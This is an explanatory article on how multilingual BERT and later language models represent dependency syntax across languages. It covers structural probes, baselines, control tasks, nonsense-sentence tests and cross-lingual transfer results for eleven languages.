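# Shared Grammar Across Languages in Multilingual BERT, and Language-Independent Features in Later Models

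## Multilingual models, hidden states and dependency trees

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. English and Spanish both have subjects and objects, mark plurals, and have a word for milk. The network could store what it learns about these things once, for both languages, or separately for each. Much of the early work on this question used multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google released in 2018. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) found that mBERT represents sentence structure in approximately the same way across the languages tested. Later studies of larger models of a different type found components that respond to one grammatical property or concept in many languages. They also found that the intermediate states of some models are easiest to read as English words.

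### How mBERT learned its languages

mBERT learned from the Wikipedias of 104 languages, as raw text with no grammar labels. The training is a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and the recipe appears in Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, a documentation page for the model. A program hides 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage. The network assigns a probability to every possible token for each gap, and the program adjusts the network's weights so that the right token becomes more probable. (Strictly, the program blanks out only 80% of the tokens it picks. It swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% alone.) In "the cats ___ milk", a network that prefers "drink" to "drinks" will do better, so keeping track of the subject and its number pays off even though nobody has supplied the notion of a subject. In a second exercise the network judges whether two passages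 stood next to each other in the original text.

All 104 languages share one vocabulary of roughly 120,000 word pieces. For example, "DNA" is the same entry in English and Chinese articles (Wu and Dredze, 2019, *Beto, Bentz, Becas*). Apart from such overlaps, the training gives no help in connecting the languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) notes that the input carries no marker for its language and that nothing explicitly pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar representations.

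The languages had very unequal amounts of training text. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) lists 15.5 GB for English Wikipedia and 10 MB for Yoruba Wikipedia. The developers narrowed the gap by sampling less from the big Wikipedias and more from the small ones, but Wu and Dredze (2020) still found, in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, that mBERT does much worse on languages with little text. A finding about mBERT may therefore not apply equally to all 104 of its languages. Chi and colleagues examined 11, since they needed languages with plenty of annotated sentences.

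*Load What You Need* (Abdaoui, Pradel and Sigel, 2020) reports that mBERT has 178 million parameters. Many papers give 110 million, which is the figure for the English-only BERT-Base. The two models have the same architecture, and the difference comes from mBERT's larger vocabulary, whose table of starting vectors takes up more than half of its parameters.

### Layers and hidden states

mBERT begins by looking up each token in that table and retrieving a vector, which is just a list of 768 numbers. At this point "bank" has the same entry in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. The network adds information about the token's position and passes the vectors through 12 layers.

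Each layer updates every vector in two steps. The first step, attention, computes weights for the tokens in the input, forms a weighted sum of their (transformed) vectors, and adds the result to the vector being updated. This is how information about "river" reaches "bank". The second step runs each vector separately through a small network and again adds the result. The updated vector still has 768 numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*, so an input of five tokens produces 60 hidden states over the 12 layers. An output layer converts those from the last layer into probabilities over the vocabulary.

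mBERT is an *encoder*: its attention runs in both directions, so in "the black cat drinks milk" the hidden state for "cat" can draw on "drinks" and "milk". A *decoder*, such as the models in the GPT and Llama families, predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Its hidden state for "cat" can draw on "the" and "black" and nothing later, and from that same hidden state the model must produce a guess at the following word. A decoder's hidden states therefore serve two purposes at once, recording the text so far and preparing the next token, which complicates any attempt to say which language they are "in".

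Research on grammar in these models has moved from encoders to decoders. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers and found that 59% studied only bidirectional models like mBERT, 28% only next-token models, and 13% both. Few papers therefore compare the two directly, and a result from mBERT may not hold for a modern decoder.

### Dependency trees

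To ask whether a model represents grammar, researchers need a description of grammar to compare it with. The usual choice is the dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, its *head*. One word, normally the main verb, has no head within the sentence and forms the root. Here are the links in "the black cat drinks milk" and its Spanish translation, "el gato negro bebe leche":

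| English link (head → dependent) | Spanish link | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| drinks → cat | bebe → gato | subject |
| drinks → milk | bebe → leche | object |
| cat → the | gato → el | determiner |
| cat → black | gato → negro | adjectival modifier |

The trees are identical although the word order differs. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Black" and "drinks" are two links apart in the English tree, as are "negro" and "bebe" in the Spanish one, even though the Spanish words are adjacent in the sentence and the English words are separated by "cat".

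Dependency trees for different languages match more closely when they follow one scheme than when they follow different linguistic traditions. Universal Dependencies (UD) provides a shared scheme and treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated according to it. The scheme links content words to each other and attaches function words to them, in order to make languages more parallel, according to UD's introduction. In "the cat sleeps in the garden", UD links "sleeps" to "garden" and attaches "in" to "garden". Finnish expresses "in" with an ending on the noun, but the link from verb to noun is the same. The treebanks covered 90 languages in November 2019 and 186 by November 2025, according to the release history in Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*.

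Some of the similarity between English and Spanish trees is therefore by design. Looking for UD trees in mBERT is still not circular, because mBERT never saw one during training. However, a model could represent grammar well in a way that agrees less across languages, and it would score lower when compared with UD.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

If hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, each would be a point on a sheet of paper. English nouns might lie in the upper half of the sheet and Spanish nouns in the lower half, with singulars on the left and plurals on the right in each half. Left-to-right would then be a *direction* that represents grammatical number, and bottom-to-top would be a direction that represents language.

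*Projecting* a point onto the left-to-right direction means keeping only its horizontal coordinate. If "cats" is at (3, 5) and "gatos" is at (3, −5), both project to 3. "Cat" at (−3, 5) and "gato" at (−3, −5) both project to −3. The result shows whether a word is singular or plural, but not which language it is in.

A useful direction can run at any angle to the axes. If a vector *u* of length 1 gives the direction, the position of a hidden state *h* along it is the dot product *u·h*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Several directions together span a *subspace*, such as the two-dimensional floor of a three-dimensional room. Chi and colleagues use a matrix *B* with *k* rows and 768 columns. Multiplying a hidden state *h* by *B* gives *k* numbers, each the dot product of *h* with one row of *B*. *B* can also stretch some directions more than others, so the term "projection"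 is slightly loose here. They choose *B* with a structural probe, a method that makes distances between the resulting points match distances in the dependency tree.

In this picture, two languages share a grammatical feature to the extent that the same direction encodes it in both. If Spanish plurals lay above Spanish singulars instead of to their right, "gato" and "gatos" would have the same horizontal position, and someone who had learned from English nouns to read number from that position couldn't tell them apart. The Spanish vectors would still encode number, but in a different direction. If Spanish plurals lay diagonally up and to the right, the English direction would partly work. Much of the later evidence is about how far features are shared in this sense.

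### Reading a property out, and changing it

There are two ways to go looking for a direction like this, and they support different conclusions.

A *probe* is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict a sentence's grammar from a language model's hidden states. They train it on sentences whose grammar is already known and leave the language model's weights fixed. If the probe does well on new sentences, the hidden states contain that grammatical information. If a probe trained only on English also does well on Spanish, which researchers call zero-shot transfer, the language model encodes the information in a similar way for both languages.

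Graichen and colleagues stress that decoding a property from a hidden state with a probe does not show that the model's predictions depend on that property. The property may be a by-product of something else the model encodes. A powerful enough probe may even compute the property itself from the identities of the words.

The alternative is to intervene by changing a hidden state in the middle of a run and observing the effect on the output. Suppose a decoder has processed "the cats" and is about to predict a verb. Researchers can remove the component that represents number and check whether "drink" is still more likely than "drinks" (*ablation*). They can copy part of a hidden state from a run on "the cat" into the run on "the cats" and check whether "drinks" becomes the more likely verb (*activation patching*). They can also add a vector that points from plural to singular (*steering*).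 *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) describes an early case of steering in mBERT. The researchers fed in English sentences, added one fixed vector to all the hidden states, and got sentences in another language that were close in meaning.

Interventions have weaknesses too. A large enough change to a hidden state may move it outside the range it occupies in ordinary use, and the result then reflects the change as much as the model. If an ablation has no effect, the model may have another way to reach the same answer. Still, interventions directly test what the model depends on, and Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies used them.

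### Transfer between languages in 2019

Engineers usually adapt a model like mBERT to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on labelled examples. In 2019 two groups fine-tuned mBERT on examples in one language and tested it in another. Their surprising results started the interest in mBERT's internal structure.

Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT for part-of-speech tagging in one language and tested it in another, using 41 languages. After fine-tuning on Urdu, which uses Arabic script, mBERT tagged Hindi words with 91% accuracy, although it had seen no labelled words in Devanagari, the script Hindi uses. Overlapping vocabulary could not explain that result. Transfer worked poorly between some other pairs, such as English to Japanese, where accuracy was 49%. Pires and colleagues attributed the difference to word order. Accuracy averaged 82% when mBERT transferred between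 subject-verb-object languages, and 67% when it transferred from those languages to subject-object-verb languages. However, transfer from subject-object-verb languages was about 64% accurate to either group, which complicates the explanation.

Wu and Dredze tested mBERT on five tasks across 39 languages, always with English as the source language, and found it competitive with the best published methods, even though some of those used dictionaries or translated text. In dependency parsing, one of the five tasks, mBERT fine-tuned on English trees identified the correct head for 81% of words in Norwegian but only 50% in Hindi, where a version fine-tuned on Hindi reached 95%.

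A third group, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, compared mBERT's vectors directly, without fine-tuning the model for a task. In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), they supposed that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. If the language part is the same for every sentence in a language, then averaging the vectors of many sentences in that language should reveal it. Subtracting that average should remove it, so that the vectors for English and Spanish sentences overlap. A simple classifier identified the language of a sentence 92% of the time before the subtraction and 28% of the time afterwards, still far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing among a hundred languages.

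They then searched for each sentence's translation by finding the nearest vector in the other language. The subtraction raised accuracy from 78% to 84%. A linear map fitted on a small set of translated sentences raised it to 98%, which suggests that the languages' vector spaces are somewhat rotated or stretched relative to each other, as well as shifted. Libovický and colleagues judged mBERT "not very language-neutral" overall. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) applied the same idea to single words, splitting each vector into a language part and a lexical part at right angles to each other.

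None of this work located grammar in particular. The transfer experiments come closest, but they rely on fine-tuning, which changes the model's representations. *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning* (2021) later showed that fine-tuning breaks up the clusters that mBERT's vectors form by language. A high transfer score therefore does not show how much common structure the model had before fine-tuning. Chi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving mBERT's weights unchanged and searching its hidden states for dependency trees.

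## How a structural probe finds syntax in a subspace

Chi and colleagues took the method they used on mBERT from earlier work on English-only models. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a network's word vectors are arranged in the shape of a dependency tree even though the network was never trained on one.

Distances can be measured between the words in a syntax tree and also between word vectors. A tree can be rebuilt from its distances alone, because two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1. So if the distances between a sentence's word vectors matched its tree distances, the whole tree could be recovered from the vectors.

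Hidden states also carry meaning, position and much else, so there is little reason to expect the raw distances between them to match distances in the parse tree. Hewitt and Manning's weaker hypothesis is that the distances match after the hidden states are multiplied by a matrix *B* that is the same for every sentence.

### Training the matrix

Take two words *i* and *j* in a sentence, with hidden states *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ from the same layer. (If the model splits a word into several tokens, the word's vector is the average of theirs.) The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by *B*, and adds up the squares of the resulting *k* numbers:

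‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

This squared distance is the probe's prediction of the tree distance *d*(*i*, *j*). A treebank supplies the true value. For a sentence of *n* words, the loss is the average error over all *n*² pairs:

(1/*n*²) Σ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

Dividing by *n*² keeps long sentences from dominating the total loss, which is the sum of the losses for all the training sentences. Training reduces this total by gradient descent, changing the entries of *B* in small steps. The probe has no other learned parameters.

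In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. Suppose *B* has two rows and maps "dogs" to (1, 0), "chase" to (0, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1).

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

The squared distances equal the tree distances, so the loss is zero. If *B* had sent "cats" to (0, 1.2) instead, the last two squared distances would be 1.44 and 2.44, each too large by 0.44. The sum counts every pair in both orders, so the loss would be 4 × 0.44 / 9, or about 0.2. Gradient descent would adjust *B* to move "cats" closer to the other two words. But the probe uses the same *B* for every sentence in the treebank, so training can't fit *B* to this sentence alone. *B* can fit the whole treebank well only if the model encodes trees in a consistent way.

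### Why the distance is squared

The plain distance between "dogs" and "cats" in the example is 1.41, which is too short for two links. Moving "cats" to (−1, 0), on the opposite side of "chase" from "dogs", would make the plain distances 1, 1 and 2.

The fix fails once the verb has a third dependent. In "dogs often chase cats", "often" also depends on "chase", so it has to be 1 from "chase" and 2 from each noun. But "cats" already occupies the only point at a plain distance of 1 from "chase" and 2 from "dogs". Squared distances avoid this conflict. "Often" can go at (0, 0, 1), in a third perpendicular direction, where its squared distances from the verb and the two nouns are 1, 2 and 2.

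Hewitt and Manning found by experiment that squaring the distance worked better, but left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical argument in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. If the root of the tree is at the origin and every other word is placed one unit from its head, in a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, then a path of *m* links consists of *m* perpendicular steps of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between its ends is *m*. Any tree of *n* words therefore fits exactly into *n* − 1 dimensions. They also proved that for any power lower than 2, some tree will not fit.

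The construction is also easy to approximate. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a network could do this by giving each word a roughly random offset from its head. Real models only come close to the ideal, in which each link has a squared length of 1. In BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

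### From distances to a score

For a sentence outside the training set, the probe produces a distance for every pair of words. A program uses these distances to find the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words without a loop and has the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from nearest to farthest and accept each link unless it would close a loop. In "dogs chase cats", the program accepts dogs–chase and chase–cats, then rejects dogs–cats.

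The tree that results has no arrows or labels. (Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to predict how many links separate each word from the root, which would recover the arrows, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.) They scored the distance probe in two ways:

- *UUAS*, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the percentage of the treebank's links that also appear in the predicted tree, leaving out punctuation.
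- *Distance correlation (DSpr.)* is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances. It compares rankings: for each word, it measures how well the probe orders the other words from near to far. The published figure is an average over sentence lengths from 5 to 50 words.

A probe can have a perfect UUAS but a lower DSpr. In "the black cat drinks milk", "black" is two links from "drinks" and three from "milk". A probe that put "black" nearer to "milk" than to "drinks" would have a lower DSpr., but it could still get every link right, because the spanning tree depends mainly on which pairs are closest. Chi and colleagues report both measures because a probe could reach 100% UUAS just by putting linked words close together and all other pairs far apart.

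On English newspaper text, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links between words in the parse trees, using the seventh layer of BERT-Base. Linking every word to the next one recovers 48.9%. The probe's predicted distances between words had an average Spearman correlation (DSpr.) of 0.85 with the distances in the parse trees.

### Results for mBERT in eleven languages

Chi and colleagues first tested whether each language has a syntactic subspace, before asking whether languages share one. They trained a separate probe on UD trees for each of 11 languages and tested it on other sentences in the same language. For comparison, they scored a left-to-right chain, in which every word links to the next, and a version of mBERT with random weights in its layers.

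| Language | Chain, UUAS | Untrained mBERT, UUAS | mBERT, UUAS | mBERT, DSpr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 0.845 |
| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 0.846 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 0.864 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 0.817 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 0.859 |
| Latvian | 47.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 0.798 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 0.812 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 | 0.807 |
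| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 0.822 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 | 0.813 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 0.777 |
| Mean | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 0.824 |

The probe beat both baselines by a wide margin in every language. The five European languages at the top of the table lead clearly in UUAS but by much less in DSpr. Chinese has the lowest score, but its gain over the better baseline (22.1 points) is almost exactly the average gain. This comparison suggests that mBERT represents Chinese syntax better than the raw scores alone would indicate.

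The probes did best on hidden states from the seventh or eighth of the 12 layers, which is typical. Graichen and colleagues collected 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was easiest to recover, and it was most often in the middle layers.

Chi and colleagues also varied *k*, the number of rows in *B*. Scores stopped improving somewhere around 64 to 128 rows, although the hidden states have 768 dimensions. A subspace with a twelfth to a sixth of the dimensions is therefore enough for everything this kind of probe can find. Chi and colleagues call it the *syntactic subspace*. Hewitt and Manning had seen the same plateau in English models.

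### Why the untrained model matters

A score of 76.8% is hard to interpret on its own. Nearly half of all links join neighbouring words, which explains the chain's score. The probe also learns from thousands of annotated sentences, so it might pick up some grammar that the language model never learned.

The untrained mBERT is a check on this. Chi and colleagues replaced the weights of the attention layers with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but kept mBERT's trained token vectors and position information. The hidden states still carry some information about which word is where, along with a random mixture of the surrounding words. A probe can use this to learn, for instance, that "the" usually attaches to a noun a little further on. With such knowledge, it scores a mean of 52.9%. The remaining 24 points of the trained model's score come from what its layers learned in training.

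That estimate is slightly too favorable to mBERT. In Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese, the probe on the untrained model did worse than the chain, which uses only word order, so the random layers evidently scramble some of the information in their input. Chi and colleagues allowed for this by comparing mBERT's result in each language with the stronger of the two baselines, which gives a mean gain of 22 points.

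Hewitt and Manning ran similar checks in English, using ELMo, an older network that builds its word vectors with recurrent layers. The probe found only 26.8% of the links from ELMo's starting vectors, which contain no information about context or position. It found 51.7%, hardly better than a chain, from weighted averages of nearby words' starting vectors. It found 59.8% with a randomly initialised recurrent layer and 77.0% with ELMo's trained first layer. The probe evidently cannot learn to parse from just any informative vectors.

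### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a different way to measure how much a probe contributes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it as a control task. "Dog" might get label 17 and "chase" label 4 in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its *selectivity*.

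For dependency links, the control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo's first layer. The linear and bilinear probes use a single matrix, while the others are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. The table gives the figures for the networks with one hidden layer.

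| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The neural network is slightly better at parts of speech than the linear probe, but it is also far better at memorising random rules, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. This favours simple probes, and the structural probe is very simple. But simplicity does not rule out memorisation, since the bilinear probe for heads is also simple and still reached 82.4% on random rules. Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe itself. Its poor performance on the untrained and context-free vectors above is better evidence that it doesn't get its scores by memorising words.

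Memorisation would also poorly explain why the structural probe works best in mBERT's seventh or eighth layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layers near the input. They use this to explain why probes on ELMo's first layer get slightly better part-of-speech accuracy but lower selectivity than probes on its second. If so, a structural probe that relied on word identity should do best in mBERT's early layers.

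*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Its method, which uses prompts to read properties out of a model, scored 74% on a control task for parts of speech, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as a baseline for probing.

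### Nonsense words

A probe that correctly links "drinks" to "milk" may have found a representation of grammar, or it may have used the fact that milk is something people drink. Comparisons with an untrained model or a control task can't show which it did. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) argued in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that the whole literature on syntactic probing had not separated syntax from meaning.

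Their test borrows from Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which puts invented words into recognisable English sentences. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English UD treebank with made-up words, wherever they had one with the right grammatical form. For example, "the cat drinks milk" might become "the flarp drines grelt", which has the same correct tree. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions, reasoning that a probe that extracts only syntax should do equally well on each.

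All the probes did worse on the nonsense. Maudslay and Cotterell used two probes on the large versions of three English models (BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, and GPT-2, a decoder). They scored the structural probe by DSpr. The *perceptron probe* computes distances in the same way but is trained directly to get the spanning tree right, so they scored it by UUAS.

The drop was largest with the perceptron probe, whose UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, though BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of the best baseline. For the structural probe, the baseline was a "majority tree", which predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length without using its words. BERT's lead over it shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, a loss of 53%, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score dropped just below that of a simple chain.

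Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes do not isolate syntax, so the probes' scores should not count as evidence about syntax alone. They explicitly decline to conclude that BERT encodes about half as much syntax as people had thought, because the drop in scores may be a weakness of the probes. The probes were trained only on sentences where meaning was a helpful guide, and nothing in their training taught them to ignore it. A fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but there were too few invented words for that.

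They add that even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than it seems. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without arrows or labels, compared with more than a billion with arrows and UD's labels. Some of the 125 are also far more common than others.

Invented words create another difficulty because they don't appear in the model's training data. Its hidden states for "flarp" may be poor for reasons unrelated to how it represents grammar. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided this by building nonsense sentences from real words. Their program replaces each content word with another from elsewhere in the treebank that has the same part of speech, the same relation to its head, and the same kinds of dependents. Language-specific rules keep details such as "a" and "an" correct. Native speakers judged between 73% and 87% of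 the resulting sentences grammatical in German, English and French, compared with 0% to 36% for an earlier method that did not use dependency relations.

This study is also closer to the question of shared grammar, because it covers Arabic, English, French, German and Russian and tests mBERT directly, alongside the multilingual decoder mGPT. Its probe is related to the structural probe but also predicts the label and direction of each link. The probe kept most of its performance on the nonsense sentences, and Arps and colleagues conclude that it learns syntax independently of meaning. Its scores fell more for mGPT than for mBERT, and more for finding the links than for labelling them.

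So meaning contributes to the scores, though for mBERT it seems to account for the smaller part. It is reasonable to treat the 76.8% as somewhat inflated.

### Nearby words and nested clauses

An average over a whole treebank can also hide systematic errors. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for such errors in BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained structural probes on the sixteenth layer, along with *polar probes*, which extend the method by also using the angle between two words' vectors to encode the type and direction of the link. They tested the probes on treebank sentences and on 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

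The probes are more likely to link two words that are close together in the sentence, whether or not the grammar links them. Adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", leaves the tree distance between them at one link. But a separation of three words cut the probes' accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A noun between a subject and its verb also causes errors. In "the mouse by the cat moves", "cat" is next to the verb, but "mouse" is its subject. The polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, which makes the tree wrong. It made more errors when the nouns were both singular or both plural, because the verb's ending then fit either one. People make related mistakes with such sentences, but rarely because of a single short phrase like "by the cat". BERT-large, which reads in both directions, had somewhat less trouble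 than the decoders.

Accuracy also declined for links far down in the tree, and at a depth of ten the trained probe did no better than the raw hidden states. Closeness mattered more than depth when the two had opposite effects. In "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the most deeply nested pair, "fox" and "protects", is also the only subject and verb next to each other, and the probes did better on pairs like this than on the outer ones.

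These results seem to conflict with an early illustration of the method in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Manning's paper. The post shows four sentences with more and more nouns between the subject and verb, and a probe on BERT-large keeps the subject and verb close in all of them. It presents these examples as a visualisation and leaves a systematic study to later work. Diego-Simón and colleagues did that study on a much larger scale and found that the pattern did not hold in general.

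The probe still recovered links far more accurately than either a guess from word order or the raw hidden states, so it cannot rely only on how close words are. Its errors may come from its training, because most links in a treebank join adjacent words and a probe that favours neighbours will usually be right. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention that the models may instead encode syntax in a curved arrangement that no single matrix can straighten out, or may represent these sentences badly. Their experiments do not show which of these three explanations is right.

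However, the probes' accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were. This fits better with Arps and colleagues' results than with the idea that the probe mainly relies on familiar word combinations. But an unexpected word in ordinary text is a much milder test than a nonsense sentence.

For mBERT, a UUAS of 77% is an average over all links. The probe is probably highly accurate on short links and much less accurate on long ones.

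### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models rely on a probe's subspace for grammar, those with higher probe scores might be expected to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. The team included Manning, who had helped devise the structural probe.

They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences, one correct and one containing an error, such as "herself" in place of "themselves" after a plural subject. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Across the 32 models, the structural probe's UUAS explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Two other syntactic probes were no better at predicting BLiMP accuracy.

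Of the 13 grammatical phenomena that BLiMP covers, only the agreement of words like "themselves" showed a significant correlation. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to predict similarities in word meaning, with no syntax involved, correlated strongly with BLiMP accuracy on irregular word forms.

An overall UUAS is perhaps too coarse for this purpose, since it averages over all links, while choosing between "drink" and "drinks" depends on one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of sentences.

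This result means that we cannot infer from a good probe score that a model handles grammar well. It does not show that the models do not use the syntactic subspace. If a probe tends to miss long links because of its own limitations, its failures will not line up with the model's, even if the model uses exactly the structure the probe is meant to measure. Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the wider literature. Of 147 probing-based studies, 85% recovered syntactic information, with little difference between grammatical phenomena, whereas the models' performance on those phenomena varied a good deal.

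Chi and colleagues said that their methods could not establish whether the structure they found affects mBERT's decisions. Answering that question requires intervening on the hidden states, as later researchers did for grammatical number. Without intervening, researchers can still use a structural probe to test whether the matrix learned from one language's trees also fits another's.

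## Whether languages share one syntactic subspace

To find out, Chi and colleagues applied the matrix *B* learned from each language's trees, unchanged, to hidden states from each of the other ten languages. They then trained probes on many languages at once.

### Transfer between eleven languages

The standard of comparison is a probe trained on the target language's own trees. On average, its UUAS is 22.0 points above the better of the two baselines (the left-to-right chain and the untrained mBERT). Chi and colleagues compared that gain with the gains from three other ways of training:

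- **One other language.** With the best source language for each target, the mean gain is 13.7 points, or 62% of 22.0.
- **The ten other languages together.** The mean gain is 15.5 points, or about 70%.
- **All 11 languages together, including the target.** The mean gain is 19.2 points, or about 88% (calculated before rounding).

The shares are slightly higher for DSpr., at 73%, 79% and 89%.

The 70% is the most useful of these figures because its probe was trained without any of the target language's trees and still achieved most of the gain that a probe can get from them. The 62% is a little high because Chi and colleagues picked the best source for each target after seeing the scores. The 88% comes from a probe that had the target language's trees in its training data.

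Results vary widely between languages, which the average does not show. The table gives gains in UUAS over the better baseline, and the last column shows how much of the gain remains when the probe is trained only on the other ten languages.

| Target | Own trees | Best single source | Ten others | All 11 | Share kept with ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 24.1 | 20.2 (Czech) | 20.7 | 22.1 | 86% |
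| Arabic | 15.7 | 11.5 (Czech) | 13.3 | 14.9 | 85% |
| Spanish | 24.1 | 20.4 (French) | 20.1 | 22.2 | 83% |
| Indonesian | 19.1 | 13.8 (French) | 15.6 | 17.9 | 82% |
| Czech | 26.4 | 17.4 (German) | 20.5 | 25.2 | 78% |
| French | 20.1 | 13.1 (Spanish) | 15.2 | 19.1 | 76% |
| Finnish | 21.4 | 14.9 (Czech) | 15.8 | 18.1 | 74% |
| German | 28.1 | 15.6 (English) | 19.8 | 24.4 | 70% |
| Farsi | 18.0 | 8.7 (Czech) | 10.7 | 15.6 | 59% |
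| English | 22.6 | 8.0 (French) | 11.5 | 18.5 | 51% |
| Chinese | 22.1 | 6.9 (English) | 7.1 | 13.7 | 32% |

Latvian keeps 20.7 points of its 24.1-point UUAS gain, while Chinese keeps only 7.1 of 22.1. Arabic does well even though it is unrelated to the other ten languages, so transfer does not require a close relative in the training data. The low figure for English is odd because mBERT was trained on more English than any other language, but English is low mainly on UUAS. On DSpr., it keeps 82% of its gain, compared with 40% for Chinese.

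A low transfer score can also mean that probes work badly within one of the languages. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained classifiers to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 17 languages, using hidden states from a multilingual decoder. The classifiers transferred worse between more dissimilar languages. But in four of the five most unusual languages, they did no better than guessing even on the language they were trained on, so there was nothing to transfer. The Chinese result in mBERT does not have this problem. A probe trained on Chinese trees gains as much over the baseline as the average probe does, while a probe trained on other languages mostly misses those trees.

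Results for individual language pairs are more mixed than the averages suggest. In 22 of the 110 ordered pairs, the transferred probe has a lower UUAS than the better baseline. Transfer also depends on direction. A probe trained on English recovers 65.3% of Arabic links, but one trained on Arabic recovers 47.2% of English links, about ten points below a probe on the untrained model. On DSpr., only eight pairs fall below the baseline, all with Chinese as source or target. Transferred probes therefore often get the rough order of the distances right while missing many of the exact links.

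### Principal angles

Transfer scores measure overlap indirectly. Chi and colleagues also compared the subspaces themselves, using *principal angles*.

Just as two lines through the same point have one angle between them, two *k*-dimensional subspaces have *k* principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. A floor and a wall meet in a line, so their first principal angle is 0°. Perpendicular to that line, one direction runs along the floor and the other up the wall, so the second angle is 90°. The angles are all 0° if the subspaces are identical, and all 90° if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

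In mBERT, the mean principal angle between two languages' subspaces ranges from 54° for French and Spanish to 62° for Czech and Chinese, so the subspaces are far from identical. If the probes had 128 rows, the number Chi and colleagues used to compare layers, the subspaces are still closer than chance, since two randomly oriented 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have a mean angle of about 69°. The mean is also a crude measure, because it gives equal weight to directions that *B* stretches a lot and directions that barely affect its distances.

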